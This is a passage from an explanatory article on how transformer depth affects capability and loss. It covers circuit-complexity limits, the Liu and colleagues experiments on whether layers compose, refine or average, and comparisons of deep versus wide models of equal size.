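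If two widely held assumptions are true, transformers of fixed depth can't do either task for inputs of every length. Threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can simulate a fixed-depth transformer whose numbers have about log n digits for an input of length n, so the transformer can't solve any problem that those circuits can't. Following the shuffles of five cups is as hard as any problem that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve. The transformer therefore can't do it if constant-depth threshold circuits can't solve all such problems, which Moitra and colleagues also had to assume. For paths in a network, the assumption is that constant-depth threshold circuits can't solve every problem that a program with logarithmic memory can.

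The theorem is about inputs of unlimited length, so it doesn't show that any particular model is too shallow for its task. Combining relationships in pairs takes one round for two relationships and four rounds for ten. A difference of three rounds is easy to miss in a model with dozens of layers, especially when a measurement averages over many tokens. Failing to find deeper computation for harder problems is therefore weaker evidence against composition than it first appears.

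Language models can also carry out successive steps without more layers. When a model writes out its reasoning, its earlier results become part of its input, and each new token passes through all the layers again. Csordás and colleagues point out that this makes up for a lack of composition within the layers.

### Refinement, averaging or composition

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) tested three explanations of what the layers do. The first is composition, in which each layer handles a new level of abstraction. The second is smooth refinement, in which the layers follow a continuous path in small steps. The third is averaging, in which many layers make similar corrections whose errors differ and partly cancel.

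In Pythia-410m, 99.6% of tokens changed by similar small amounts throughout the middle layers. The few exceptions that the researchers checked were the first tokens of documents. Deeper Pythia models made smaller changes per layer, roughly in inverse proportion to their depth. If each layer added a level of abstraction, simple tokens would instead stop changing early, and deeper models would add new layers after the ones they share with shallower models.

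The other two explanations predict different effects of depth on the loss. Suppose a model has ℓ layers and their errors are independent.

- With averaging, each layer contributes an error of about 1/ℓ. Independent errors add up like the steps of a random walk, so the total is about √ℓ · 1/ℓ = 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss grows like the square of the error, so the part of the loss that depends on depth falls like 1/ℓ.
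- With smooth refinement, each step has an error of about 1/ℓ². The total error is about 1/ℓ^1.5, and the loss falls like 1/ℓ³.

Liu and colleagues confirmed both predictions in small networks trained to imitate a 128-layer network. When that network's layers were identical, which makes its path smooth, the exponent approached 3 by the end of training. When its layers were independent and random, the exponent stayed close to 1. They also fitted results from about 200 language models that other researchers had trained and found an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, which favours averaging.

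The small networks never had to learn a hierarchical function, so the experiment doesn't show how composition would affect the loss. Liu and colleagues also accept a weaker form of composition, in which groups of layers carry out different steps and the layers within each group average out their errors. In their example, a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" by using one group of layers to gather information about the Space Needle and a later group to extract "Seattle". This would fit the results for the FFT and for products, where the first few layers bring most of the saving and a model with dozens of layers has many left over.

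### Deep or wide at the same size

Comparisons between models of equal size measure the benefit of depth most directly, whatever its cause. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two language models that need the same amount of computation and have 1.01 billion weights each, excluding those that represent the vocabulary. The 36-layer model was consistently better than the 9-layer model, which was about twice as wide.

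More layers don't always help. Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, trained 30 transformers with 17 million to 7 billion weights. A model with 64 layers and 6.38 billion weights had a loss 0.12 higher than one with 32 layers and 6.86 billion. The 32-layer model is 7.5% larger, but this is too small a difference to explain the gap in loss. Liu and colleagues quote an exponent of 0.34 for the effect of size on loss, which means that 7.5% more weights reduce the size-dependent part of the loss by about 2.4%. For that reduction to reach 0.12, the size-dependent part would have to be about 5, which is more than the entire loss of such a model.

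The two comparisons are compatible if the best depth is intermediate and depends on the model's size. Fahim and Karim estimate that with ten times as much computation, the best model has about 1.3 times as many layers and is 2.2 times as wide. But Liu and colleagues' fit implies that depth and width should grow in proportion to each other.

Fahim and Karim also report that, beyond a depth that depends on the width, adding layers raises the loss even though it adds weights. The deeper model can still compute everything the shallower one can, because a new transformer layer that adds zero leaves the output unchanged. The higher loss must therefore come from training, which extra layers make harder beyond that depth.
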